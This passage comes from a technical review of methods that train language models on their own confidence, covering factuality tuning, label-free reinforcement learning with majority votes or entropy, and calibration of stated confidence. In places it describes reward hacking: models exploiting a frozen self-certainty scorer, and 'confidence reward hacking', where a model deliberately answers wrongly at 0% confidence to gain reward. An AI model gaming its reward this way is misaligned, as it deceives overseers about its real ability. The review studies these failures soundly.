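In the Wikipedia variant, a fact-checking model judges whether the relevant article supports each claim. Training on confidence removed errors from biographies about as well, leaving fewer than the Wikipedia variant on Llama-1 and almost the same number on Llama-2. But the Wikipedia variant produced more correct claims, by 4.2 and 5.75 respectively. Both methods average over claims, so averaging alone can't explain this gap. A more likely reason is that agreement scores are low for facts the model knows only weakly, even when it gets them right, while the Wikipedia variant gives those claims a full score.

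On medical questions, confidence was also worse at removing errors, possibly because of how GPT-3.5 phrased the questions. The prompt's medical examples include yes-or-no questions that contain the claim, such as whether the symptoms of breast cancer include a change in the breast's size or shape. If every answer is "yes" or "no", the largest group of answers can't fall below 50%, and a model that tends to agree will give false claims a high score.

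A method that takes less compute skips the questions and asks the model to fill in the names and other entities in its own text again. In experiments that used twelve answers per question instead of twenty, this method produced biographies with 12.7 correct claims and 6.3 errors, compared with 12.2 and 2.6 for the method with questions. On medical answers in the same experiments, both methods reached 67.3% accuracy.

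The other choice was how to group the answers. Using GPT-3.5 to judge whether two answers mean the same thing gave 13.7 correct claims and 4.2 errors in biographies. Simple word matching removed more errors. Tian and colleagues suspect that word matching is always wrong in the same direction, while GPT-3.5 makes errors in both. A consistent bias would leave the order of the scores mostly unchanged.

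These experiments also give a rough idea of how noisy the results are. Word matching with twelve answers is almost the same as the main method, yet its count of correct claims in biographies is at least 0.9 higher than either main result. Llama-2's loss of 0.9 correct claims could therefore be chance, especially since the test set had only 59 people.

Human fact-checkers also found that training improved accuracy, but they checked only the variant trained on Wikipedia scores. They rated Llama-1's biographies as 58.2% accurate before training and 84.6% after, and its medical answers as 66.2% accurate before and 83.8% after. The claim counts for the confidence-trained models come from FactScore, an automatic procedure that extracts claims and compares them with Wikipedia.

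### Asking the model about each claim

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, replaced sampling agreement with self-evaluation. They show the model a question and a proposed answer, with the options (A) true and (B) false. For a biography, GPT-3.5 still extracts the claims and writes a question for each, but the proposed answer is the claim itself.

The 7-billion-parameter Llama models turned out to be overconfident judges, so Zhang and colleagues added a stage that trains the judge first. They took about 82,000 prompts from Wikipedia and from BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, and sampled thirty answers to each. Another model compared every answer with a reference answer and marked it as correct or incorrect. For a question q and an answer a, the judge then learned to minimise

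$$-\log \sigma\big(\log \pi_\phi(r_+ \mid q,a) - \log \pi_\phi(r_- \mid q,a)\big),$$

where r₊ is the right verdict on the answer, r₋ is the wrong one, and π_φ is the judge. Repeated answers stayed in the data, which gives more weight to the answers the model produces most often.

This stage brings in outside information because the judge learns from nearly 2.5 million labelled verdicts, although the reference answers come from different tasks than the ones in the final test. The judge's AUROC rose from 0.798 to 0.847 on CommonsenseQA. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it rose from 0.513, which is close to guessing, to 0.590, so the judge was still weak on the questions where a model is most likely to be confidently wrong.

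In the preference step, the model writes thirty responses to each prompt, and the judge scores them. The top 30% count as preferred for Llama-1 and the top 50% for Llama-2, and DPO trains on every pairing of a preferred response with one of the rest. The table shows claim counts in biographies and includes Zhang and colleagues' own run of the sampling-agreement method. The base model was given five worked examples in its prompt.

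| Training signal | Llama-1 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.70 correct, 16.92 incorrect | 8.84 correct, 12.65 incorrect |
| Sampling agreement | 10.98 correct, 21.33 incorrect | 12.64 correct, 16.16 incorrect |
| Self-evaluation, untrained judge | 6.21 correct, 13.19 incorrect | 8.46 correct, 11.17 incorrect |
| Self-evaluation, trained judge | 8.54 correct, 13.49 incorrect | 12.12 correct, 14.44 incorrect |

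With the trained judge, Llama-1 made more correct claims and fewer errors. Llama-2's biographies contained 1.8 more errors but 3.3 more correct claims, so its accuracy also rose. With the untrained judge, both models made fewer errors but also fewer correct claims, as in Tian and colleagues' biographies.

The run with sampling agreement is harder to reconcile with the original results. In the original biographies, training on this signal removed errors and shortened the text, but here errors rose by about a quarter on both models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from their smaller number of training prompts, which was only 50 for biographies. Response length seems to depend on details of the setup beyond the choice of signal, so a trainer can't assume that training on confidence will make a model say less.

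On TruthfulQA, the share of Llama-2's written answers that were truthful rose from 50.4% to 55.1% with the trained judge. It fell to 44.5% with the untrained judge, and to 44.4% in a variant that preferred the largest group of answers with the same meaning. The variant's drop may be partly due to fewer non-answers, such as "I have no comment", which TruthfulQA counts as truthful but uninformative. Informative answers rose from 88.2% to 97.8% in the variant, so the model was attempting more questions and getting many of them wrong. The share of its answers that were both truthful and informative still rose, from 39.0% to 42.3%.

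Zhang and colleagues read 100 of the wrong answers that remained after training with the better judge. Some repeated superstitions, such as the idea that a black cat brings bad luck, and others accepted a false premise in the question, such as a confirmed link between vaccines and autism. They suggest correcting such errors with human-labelled data.

### Newer models and better scoring rules

Both methods come from early in this research and used small models that are now several generations old. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, applied the idea to Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, two instruction-tuned models from 2024, and removed GPT-3.5 from the procedure. The model writes thirty responses to each prompt, and each sentence counts as a claim. A small language model groups sentences with similar meanings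 across all thirty responses. A response gains one point for each sentence whose group has at least two members and loses one point for every other sentence. DPO then trains the model on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring response to each prompt.

This method scores the sentence the model wrote, so a response that says "flutist" when 29 others say "cellist" loses a point. It also adds up the points instead of averaging them, so any claim that another response repeats raises the total, even if that claim is weaker than the rest of the response.

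Multiplying each model's accuracy by its number of claims gives approximate counts. LongFact is a set of prompts that call for long factual answers.

| Model and test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, LongFact | 97 correct, 24 incorrect | 118 correct, 26 incorrect |
| Llama-3-8B, biographies | 34 correct, 27 incorrect | 39 correct, 29 incorrect |
| Phi-3-mini, LongFact | 70 correct, 20 incorrect | 60 correct, 11 incorrect |
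| Phi-3-mini, biographies | 37 correct, 52 incorrect | 35 correct, 32 incorrect |

The same method made Llama-3's responses longer and Phi-3's shorter. Accuracy rose in all four cases, but Llama-3's responses contained slightly more errors than before, and Phi-3's contained fewer correct claims. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the models repeat themselves. Phi-3 had three groups of sentences that missed the threshold for every one that met it, while Llama-3 had 1.8. Long responses from Phi-3 therefore tended to lose points, so DPO favoured short ones.

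Training on agreement raised the accuracy of Phi-3's biographies to 51.8%. Training the model to prefer the shortest response cut the biographies to about eleven claims but left accuracy at 42.8%, close to where it had started, so brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement. Training on agreement also beat FactAlign, which trains on claims checked against Wikipedia, in three of the four cases.

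After a second round of training on Phi-3, the responses' average agreement score rose from 1.27 to 2.30, but the accuracy of the biographies fell from 51.8% to 48.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. Judged by the agreement score alone, the second round would have looked like an improvement, so each round needs a check against outside facts.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of correct claims more directly in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B (2024) using its self-evaluation as the signal. On LongFact, the share of claims with support rose from 68.5% to 71.8%, but the number of supported claims per response fell from roughly 39 to 15. GPT-4.1 compared the original and trained models' answers for factuality and completeness, and preferred the trained model's in only 8.6% of cases. This is the clearest case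 of withholding among these experiments, since the model could evidently produce far more supported claims than it did after training.

To prevent this, Li and colleagues rewarded the model for including facts it could already produce. They sampled eight responses to each prompt from the base model, checked the claims against Wikipedia and collected the supported ones in a checklist. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning with GRPO, rewarding each response for covering the checklist and for the average truthfulness of its claims, as scored by a separate model trained on the same checks. On LongFact, the number of supported claims rose to about 50 and the supported share to 70.4%. With the truthfulness reward alone, accuracy rose further, but the number of supported claims on questions drawn from Wikipedia articles fell from about 21 to 12.

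Li and colleagues also used their rewards to choose DPO pairs for a related 14-billion-parameter model. Supported claims on LongFact rose only from about 26 to 28, whereas training the same model with GRPO raised them to 43. Fixed pairs seem to be a weak way to get more claims from a model, perhaps because they contain only responses the model already writes.

The researchers checked the checklist against Wikipedia, so the label records which facts the model can state and Wikipedia supports, rather than the model's confidence. They did this because a model's knowledge may be wrong, and training it to stay within that knowledge could reinforce the mistakes. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) also uses outside labels of which claims are correct. Its reward subtracts a fixed penalty for every claim, because otherwise a model could raise its reward by padding its answers. If a correct claim earns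 one point, making a claim raises the expected reward only when its chance of being right exceeds the penalty, so the trainer can directly control how cautious the model becomes by setting the penalty.

It is still unclear whether preference tuning on confidence helps the strongest current models. The DPO results come from models released by early 2025 with at most 14 billion parameters. Larger models might be better at judging themselves, as Kadavath and colleagues' results suggest, but extensive post-training can damage the calibration these methods depend on.

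### Training a model to say it isn't sure

*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) uses the model's confidence to teach it to admit uncertainty rather than drop doubtful claims, which would leave the reader unaware of the doubt. A frozen copy of the model answers each training question, and its confidence is measured as the average log-probability of the words in its answer. If confidence falls below a threshold, the training target is "I'm not sure". Otherwise, the target is that answer. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, without preference pairs or correctness labels.

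The signal's AUROC was 0.73 to 0.86, even for a model with one billion parameters. The paper concludes that training on this signal is competitive with the same procedure using correctness labels. Still, a signal in that range misorders 14% to 27% of pairs of correct and incorrect answers, so the training data will replace some correct answers with "I'm not sure" and keep some confident errors as targets. The threshold determines the balance between these two mistakes.

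*KnowRL* (2025) tries to teach a model the limits of its abilities. The model invents a task and judges several times whether it could do it. Its reward is the share of judgments that agree with the majority. This reward does not depend on whether the model can do the task, so a model that called every task feasible would earn the maximum.

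## Reinforcement learning that rewards certainty

KnowRL is one of several methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself, or for being certain, without checking whether it is right. Researchers have tried these methods mainly on mathematics, where a program can easily compare final answers. The signal that scores the responses usually changes as the model learns, unlike in preference tuning.

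### The three rewards

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned sampling agreement into a label. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), trains a model on the questions of a test without showing it the answers. The model answers each question 64 times, a program extracts the final answers, and the most common one, â, becomes the label. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the responses with the reward

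$$r_{\text{vote}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a(y)=\hat a(x),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where a(y) is the final answer in response y. A response earns the full reward if it reaches the popular answer by any route, so training pushes the model towards a single answer to each question.

The method in Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewards certainty about every token instead. Its reward, self-certainty, is

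$$r_{\text{cert}}(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response, y_{<t} is the text before token t, and U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The score is zero if the model's predictions match U, and it rises as the probability concentrates on a few tokens.

Entropy minimization has almost the same aim. Its reward is

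$$r_{\text{ent}}(x,y)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where the entropy H is largest when all tokens are equally likely and zero when one token has all the probability. A variant called trajectory-level entropy averages the log-probability of the tokens the model actually wrote.

With a vocabulary of two tokens, if the model's probabilities go from 50/50 to 90/10 and then to 99/1, self-certainty rises from 0 to 0.51 and then to 1.61, while the entropy reward rises from −0.69 to −0.33 and then to −0.06. The entropy reward can't go above zero, but self-certainty keeps growing as the less likely token's probability approaches zero. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that training on self-certainty or either form of entropy makes the model's outputs less varied.

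### How accuracy can rise while confidence becomes useless

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 70 of them, it gives the right answer with 60% probability and one wrong answer with 40%. On the other 30, these probabilities are reversed. If it answers each question once, it gets an average of 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54 right. Training on the majority vote until the model always gives its most common answer raises this to 70, but also makes the model completely certain of its 30 wrong answers.

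| Stage | Probability of the answer given | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 60 | 42 |
| Before training | 40% | 40 | 12 |
| After training | 100% | 100 | 70 |

Before training, the model's more probable answers were right 70% of the time and its less probable ones 30% of the time. Confidence differed from accuracy by 10 percentage points in both groups, and its AUROC was 0.69. Training reinforced the 30 wrong answers and widened the gap to 30 points. The AUROC fell to 0.5 because all the answers now have the same confidence.

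The KL penalty could in principle stop this. If the majority answer has probability p under the reference model and the label stays fixed, the policy that best trades the reward against the penalty gives that answer a probability of

$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

At β = 1, a probability of 60% would rise to only 80%. But typical runs use a β of 0.001 to 0.005, which makes p* practically 100%. GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group, so the formula is only a rough guide.

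In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove that repeated training on the majority vote converges to certainty about the initial majority answer, provided that this answer stays the most common and every update makes it more probable. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a similar result, which holds whether or not the answer is true. He, Zuo and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 mathematics problems one at a time, using trajectory-level entropy. The model's preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them.

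### The early gains

The gains in mathematics are large. The table gives Zuo and colleagues' results, in percent, before and after training. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
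| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Self-certainty produced smaller but substantial gains. Zhao and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems, which raised the model's accuracy on MATH500 from 54.4% to 61.2%. Training the same model on correct answers raised it to 63.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, self-certainty raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on correct answers lowered it to 8.5%.

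Some of these improvements are in formatting. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on self-certainty, they recorded whether each response to MATH500 had the right answer and whether it put the answer in the required box.

| Response | Before training | Step 20 | Step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right format | 260 | 288 | 261 |
| Right answer, wrong format | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, right format | 169 | 204 | 233 |
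| Wrong answer, wrong format | 36 | 2 | 2 |

After 20 steps, the benchmark credited the model with 28 more correct answers, although the total number of right answers had fallen from 291 to 289. After 40 steps, the total was down to 261. (The paper gives it as 235, but that is what its wrong answers add up to.)

### Can a model do better than its own vote?

Supporters of these methods argue that they sharpen knowledge the model already has. In the worked example, the model's most common answer was right on 70 questions, but it gave that answer only 60% of the time. Without this training, a user could get the same 70 right answers by sampling many times and taking the most common answer. Training would make the repeated sampling unnecessary, but it would also remove the 60/40 split, which signals possible errors.

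Zuo and colleagues report gains beyond this limit. On AMC, a set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's single answers after training were over 20 percentage points more accurate than its majority vote before training. They suggest that the labels improve as the model does, and that even wrong labels often produce the right reward. For example, if the correct answer is 5 and the majority answer is 7, a response of 9 still earns nothing, as it should. On AIME 2024, 37% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were.

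The 92% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it includes the many wrong answers that correctly received no reward. There were many because the model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its responses on average. When the label is wrong, every rewarded response is also wrong, and GRPO makes those responses more probable.

A better explanation may be that training on one problem affects the model's answers to others. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority vote was almost always wrong, and its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved. In another experiment, training on problems where the highest-scoring response was mostly wrong corrected the model's answers to two unseen problems. The model can't have learned the right answers from wrong labels, so it must have gained something more general, such as better formatting or a more consistent way of working.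 *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that gains can also come from spurious rewards or from test questions that were in the training data, and says the question of when label-free training works "remains unsettled".

### Collapse and overconfidence

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding agreement with the majority vote among 32 answers per question. The model's accuracy on held-out competition problems peaked at about double that of the original. But when it trained on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 difficult problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while a model trained on correct answers kept improving.

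As accuracy collapsed, the self-generated reward jumped. The model had started giving nearly the same final answer to every question, which guarantees a unanimous vote. This failure is worse than the one in the worked example, where the model only became surer of mistakes it already made, because here it also began to miss questions it had been answering correctly. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this was possible from the start because the reward depends only on agreement.

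Self-certainty and entropy rewards can fail in other ways. The table shows MATH500 results from Zhang and colleagues, in percent. Each reward's name is followed by the model trained with it.

| Reward and model | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty, Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 45.4 |
| Self-certainty, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 49.6 |
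| Self-certainty, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| Token entropy, Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 78.8 |

Despite the good result in the last row, the same Qwen3-4B run fell from 50.0% to 30.8% on AIME 2025, so one benchmark can hide a decline on another. Zhang and colleagues attribute the declines to the loss of words such as "but", "wait" and "check", which often introduce a correction. In one problem, the model had to find the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1. The original Qwen3-1.7B found the right answer, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking it until it ran out of space. After 40 steps of entropy training, it gave the right answer in a short response. After 80 steps, it added up the x terms incorrectly and answered −5x + 3 without checking.

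They use "overconfidence" to mean this kind of shallow reasoning and early conclusion, not measured calibration error. Zhao and colleagues present evidence that confidence can remain informative. After their training, the model was more confident overall, but its self-certainty separated right answers from wrong ones on MATH500 better than after training on correct answers, although good separation doesn't establish calibration. So the complete loss of information in the worked example is the limit of this kind of training, and a shorter run may stop well before it.

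Findings also differ on which models benefit. Zhang and colleagues found that base models improved at first while instruction-tuned models got worse. They attributed the difference to the greater variety in base models' outputs. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that entropy minimization improved instruction-tuned models on several mathematics benchmarks and GPQA. In experiments by He and colleagues, base models from the Qwen and Llama families collapsed sooner than versions with further training. Base models may gain more from a short run but be more likely to collapse in a long one.

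### How far the training scales

He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent collapse by varying the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses for five rewards. Nearly every setting eventually made Qwen3-1.7B-Base worse. Even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the DAPO dataset. Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because every extra token lowers the product. The entropy rewards led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

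Training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, but training on 512 or more collapsed. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorize its answers to a few problems without changing much else, whereas a large set changes its general behaviour. This would explain why TTRL, which trains on small tests, looks safer than training on a large collection. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces collapse to a shared component of the changes that different problems cause in the model. Removing this component prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse. Theories that consider one problem at a time can't explain this.

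Collapse also occurs outside mathematics. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), both majority voting and self-certainty eventually failed when Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on science questions. Only a mathematics-specialized model trained on mathematics with majority voting remained stable in long runs, and the same model collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty.

### Remedies

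*Early stopping.* Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, with their correct answers, and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked. Performance on other tests was close to its best then, so a small set of labels was enough to avoid the collapse. However, stopping at peak accuracy wouldn't prevent overconfidence. In the worked example, accuracy is highest when the model is completely certain of everything, so a trainer who wants useful confidence also needs to track calibration on the labelled set.

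The same researchers took majority votes from the original model once and used them as fixed labels. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. Because the labels differed between questions, the policy could no longer earn rewards by giving one answer to every question. But freezing had the opposite effect when Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the model to score self-certainty. After about 100 updates, the policy had learned to exploit the scorer, its responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. Training remained stable when the scorer changed with the policy.

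The difference probably comes from whether the copy supplies fixed labels or scores. A fixed label matches only one answer to a question, while a frozen scorer gives a number to any text, so the policy can learn to produce text that scores well for the wrong reasons. But fixed labels preserve all of the original model's mistakes. In the worked example, they would still train the model to give the 30 wrong answers.

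*Choosing questions by agreement.* Training only on the third of DAPO with the highest agreement delayed collapse, and Shafayat and colleagues report that accuracy was comparable to training on the whole set with correct answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) similarly rewards the majority answer only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers. Choosing questions this way helps when agreement is a good guide to accuracy, but it wouldn't help in the worked example, where agreement is 60% on all 100 questions, or with a misconception that the model repeats every time. Ordinary voting can't distinguish weak agreement from strong because it reduces all the samples to a single label, as *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

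Shafayat et al. and Zhao et al. propose mixing correct answers into training but leave the experiments to future work. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead checks the majority answer with an external tool, which can stop a common wrong answer from gaining votes in every round.

A related approach is to have the model check its own work on tasks where checking is easy. He and colleagues tried this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The model's checks became less accurate at around step 200, as the policy began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered and the model kept improving. The model did much better than with an entropy reward. An instruction-tuned model went from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%. Self-evaluation works here because the model can verify a solution with simple arithmetic.

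### What this means for factual claims

The evidence on factual questions is thin. GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, require knowledge but also reasoning. On GPQA, Zuo and colleagues' models gained at most 4.9 percentage points, and one lost 1.4, even though they trained on the test questions. On MMLU-Pro, Zhao and colleagues' model scored 37.7% before training and 37.9% after, while training on correct mathematics answers instead raised the score to 40.3%. Collapse during mathematics training doesn't always spread to such tests. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), models trained by majority vote performed similarly on MMLU-Pro and two programming tests before and after their mathematics performance collapsed, because the damage was mostly in the final answers.

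None of these experiments trained a model to write biographies or medical answers and then counted the correct and incorrect claims, as Tian and colleagues did after training on preference pairs. They therefore can't show whether a model rewarded for certainty would leave out facts it was unsure of. A model has little opportunity to do this on a benchmark that requires an answer to every question. Voting is also harder to apply to open-ended text, which has no single final answer to compare.

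Results on facts will probably be worse. A model can often correct a calculation by working through it again, but more reasoning won't supply a birthday it never learned. Common misconceptions also tend to produce the same wrong answer repeatedly, unlike hard mathematics problems, so the majority vote would reward those misconceptions. Even when wrong answers vary, as with the conflicting dates a model gave for Kalai's birthday, one could be slightly more common than the others. Training on the majority vote would then push the model to give that date every time, and its confidence, measured by agreement between samples, would be 100%.

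## Training stated confidence to match internal confidence

Training can also change the confidence a model expresses without changing its answers, whether that confidence is a number ("90% confident") or a hedge ("probably"). The goal can be to make stated confidence faithful, meaning it matches the model's internal confidence, such as the agreement between its sampled answers, or calibrated, meaning it matches the model's accuracy.

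### Two targets, two rewards

Let q be the confidence a model states in an answer and c its internal confidence. Let z be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared-error rewards for the two targets are

$$r_{\text{faithful}}=-(q-c)^2, \qquad r_{\text{calibrated}}=-(q-z)^2.$$

Suppose a model is internally 90% sure of its answers to a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. The faithful reward is highest when the model says 90%. The calibrated reward depends on whether each answer is correct, and its average is

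$$-\big[0.6\,(1-q)^2+0.4\,q^2\big]=-(q-0.6)^2-0.24,$$

which is highest when the model says 60%.

| Stated confidence | Faithful reward | Average calibrated reward |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | −0.33 |
| 75% | −0.02 | −0.26 |
| 60% | −0.09 | −0.24 |

The model that says 90% is honest, because it reports the confidence it has. But a user who trusts the number will expect one error in ten answers and get four. The faithful reward can't correct this, since c comes from the model's own samples and would be the same if every answer were wrong. The calibrated reward can correct it, but someone has to supply the correct answers to compute z.

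The example treats internal confidence as a single number, although different signals can disagree. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a 2026 paper on a model that predicts events, forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right 44% of the time. A probe for correctness ranked the forecasts about as well as the stated numbers, but had less than half the calibration error (0.044 against 0.093). If we treat the probe's output as the model's internal confidence, the two targets are nearly the same for this model, and its overconfidence is mostly in the numbers it states.

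### How far untrained models are from faithful

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, tested five Gemini and GPT models on factual questions. They measured each answer's decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would give the claim based only on its wording. They also measured the model's confidence, which is the share of twenty further samples that don't contradict the claim. For example, if a model answers "flute" and nineteen of the twenty samples contradict that, its confidence in "flute" is 5%. An answer's faithfulness is one minus the gap between decisiveness and confidence. To calculate the overall score, cMFG, they sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged faithfulness across the groups, giving each group equal weight.

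With an ordinary prompt, the models scored 0.52 to 0.57 and never hedged, even when their sampled answers disagreed. Asking for hedges raised Gemini Ultra's score to 0.70 on PopQA, which covers many obscure people and works, but only to 0.59 on Natural Questions, which uses questions from real users. Adding worked examples lowered its PopQA score to 0.53. GPT-4's best score was 0.63. The hedges matched the models' confidence only weakly, so models sometimes hedged claims they were sure of and left uncertain ones unhedged.

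The score can reward uniform hedging. A model that hedged every claim at 50% would be off by about 45 percentage points in the highest and lowest groups, 5 points in the middle ones, and 25 on average. It would score about 0.75, higher than any of the prompted models. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) describes 0.5 as the result when decisiveness is unrelated to confidence, which is true of a model that always sounds certain but not of one that always hedges at 50%.

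### Training for faithfulness

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to hedge its answers according to how consistent they are. The model first answers each of 5,654 PopQA questions ten times. Each answer gets a hedge from a fixed scale, based on the share of the other nine that don't contradict it, such as "likely" for 55–70% and "certain" above 90%. Another language model works the hedge into the sentence, or a template adds it at the end. The original model is then fine-tuned on these hedged answers. The training data include all ten answers to each question, which preserves the model's original mix of answers.

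The table shows cMFG on PopQA questions held out from training.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for hedges | Trained, hedge in sentence | Trained, hedge at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The 13-billion-parameter model did almost as well on Natural Questions (0.76) and TriviaQA (0.77), which were not in the training data. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way can still be confidently wrong.

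DPO has been less reliable. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues, 2025) paired each multiple-choice response with a copy that replaced the stated confidence with the probability the model had given to its chosen letter, and always treated the copy as the preferred response. Averaged over four tests, the gap between stated and internal confidence fell from 9.9 to 5.0 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B, but rose from 23.0 to 48.9 for Mistral-7B and from 38.7 to 44.0 for Llama-3.2-3B. Even Gemma may simply have learned to state high numbers, since most of its confidence values were already between 90% and 100%. DPO may suit this task poorly because it trains the model to prefer one number over another without measuring how far off either is.

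Reinforcement learning can directly reward a model for stating confidence that matches its internal confidence. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026), a model gives a confidence score for each sentence, and GRPO rewards scores that are close to how consistently the model's sampled responses agree with that sentence. The model also predicts what share of its scores are close. If a response is more faithful than average, an accurate prediction can increase the faithfulness part of its training signal, at most doubling it. Another model then turns the scores into hedges. Liu and colleagues report results up to 63% better than with standard reinforcement learning, and say that training on a single dataset also improved results on other tasks.

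Their reward also includes correctness and calibration, so this method needs correct answers too. Where the targets conflict, combining them produces a compromise. In the 90%/60% example, the sum of the two squared-error rewards is highest at a stated confidence of 75%, which is neither faithful nor calibrated.

Prompting takes less compute than training. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists this method alongside *MetaFaith* (2025), which improves faithfulness through prompts alone. According to Liu and colleagues, such prompting lowers a model's accuracy and depends on how well the model follows instructions.

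### Training against correct answers

The calibrated reward has a loophole if the model also chooses the answer. In the example, the best the model can earn by trying is −0.24 on average. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence, it earns zero, the maximum. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for a correct answer:

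$$r=z-(q-z)^2.$$

A model that has probability p of being right and states p as its confidence receives an average reward of p², so its reward rises with its chance of being right. This provably holds for squared error, but not for every scoring rule that rewards calibration. One exception is the logarithmic score, which gives log q for a correct answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence.

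| Reward | Best answer, stated at 60% | Deliberate error, stated at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error only | −0.24 | 0 |
| Correctness plus squared error | 0.36 | 0 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.07 | 0 |

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this loophole confidence reward hacking and report that models exploited it selectively on practical datasets. They also show that a squared-error penalty avoids the loophole only if it is weighted no more heavily than correctness. If it has twice the weight, giving up earns a higher expected reward whenever the best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right.

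Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to make the answers less certain.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score but avoids the loophole another way. The model answers first and then states its confidence, and training treats the answer as fixed and rewards only the confidence. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on TriviaQA.

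The table compares Qwen with the same model trained on correctness alone, and Llama with the same model before training.

| Model and test | Comparison | Trained on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | calibration error 0.37, accuracy 63.0% | calibration error 0.03, accuracy 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, six other tests | calibration error 0.46, accuracy 53.9% | calibration error 0.21, accuracy 56.2% |
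| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | calibration error 0.35, accuracy 63.1% | calibration error 0.02, accuracy 63.1% |
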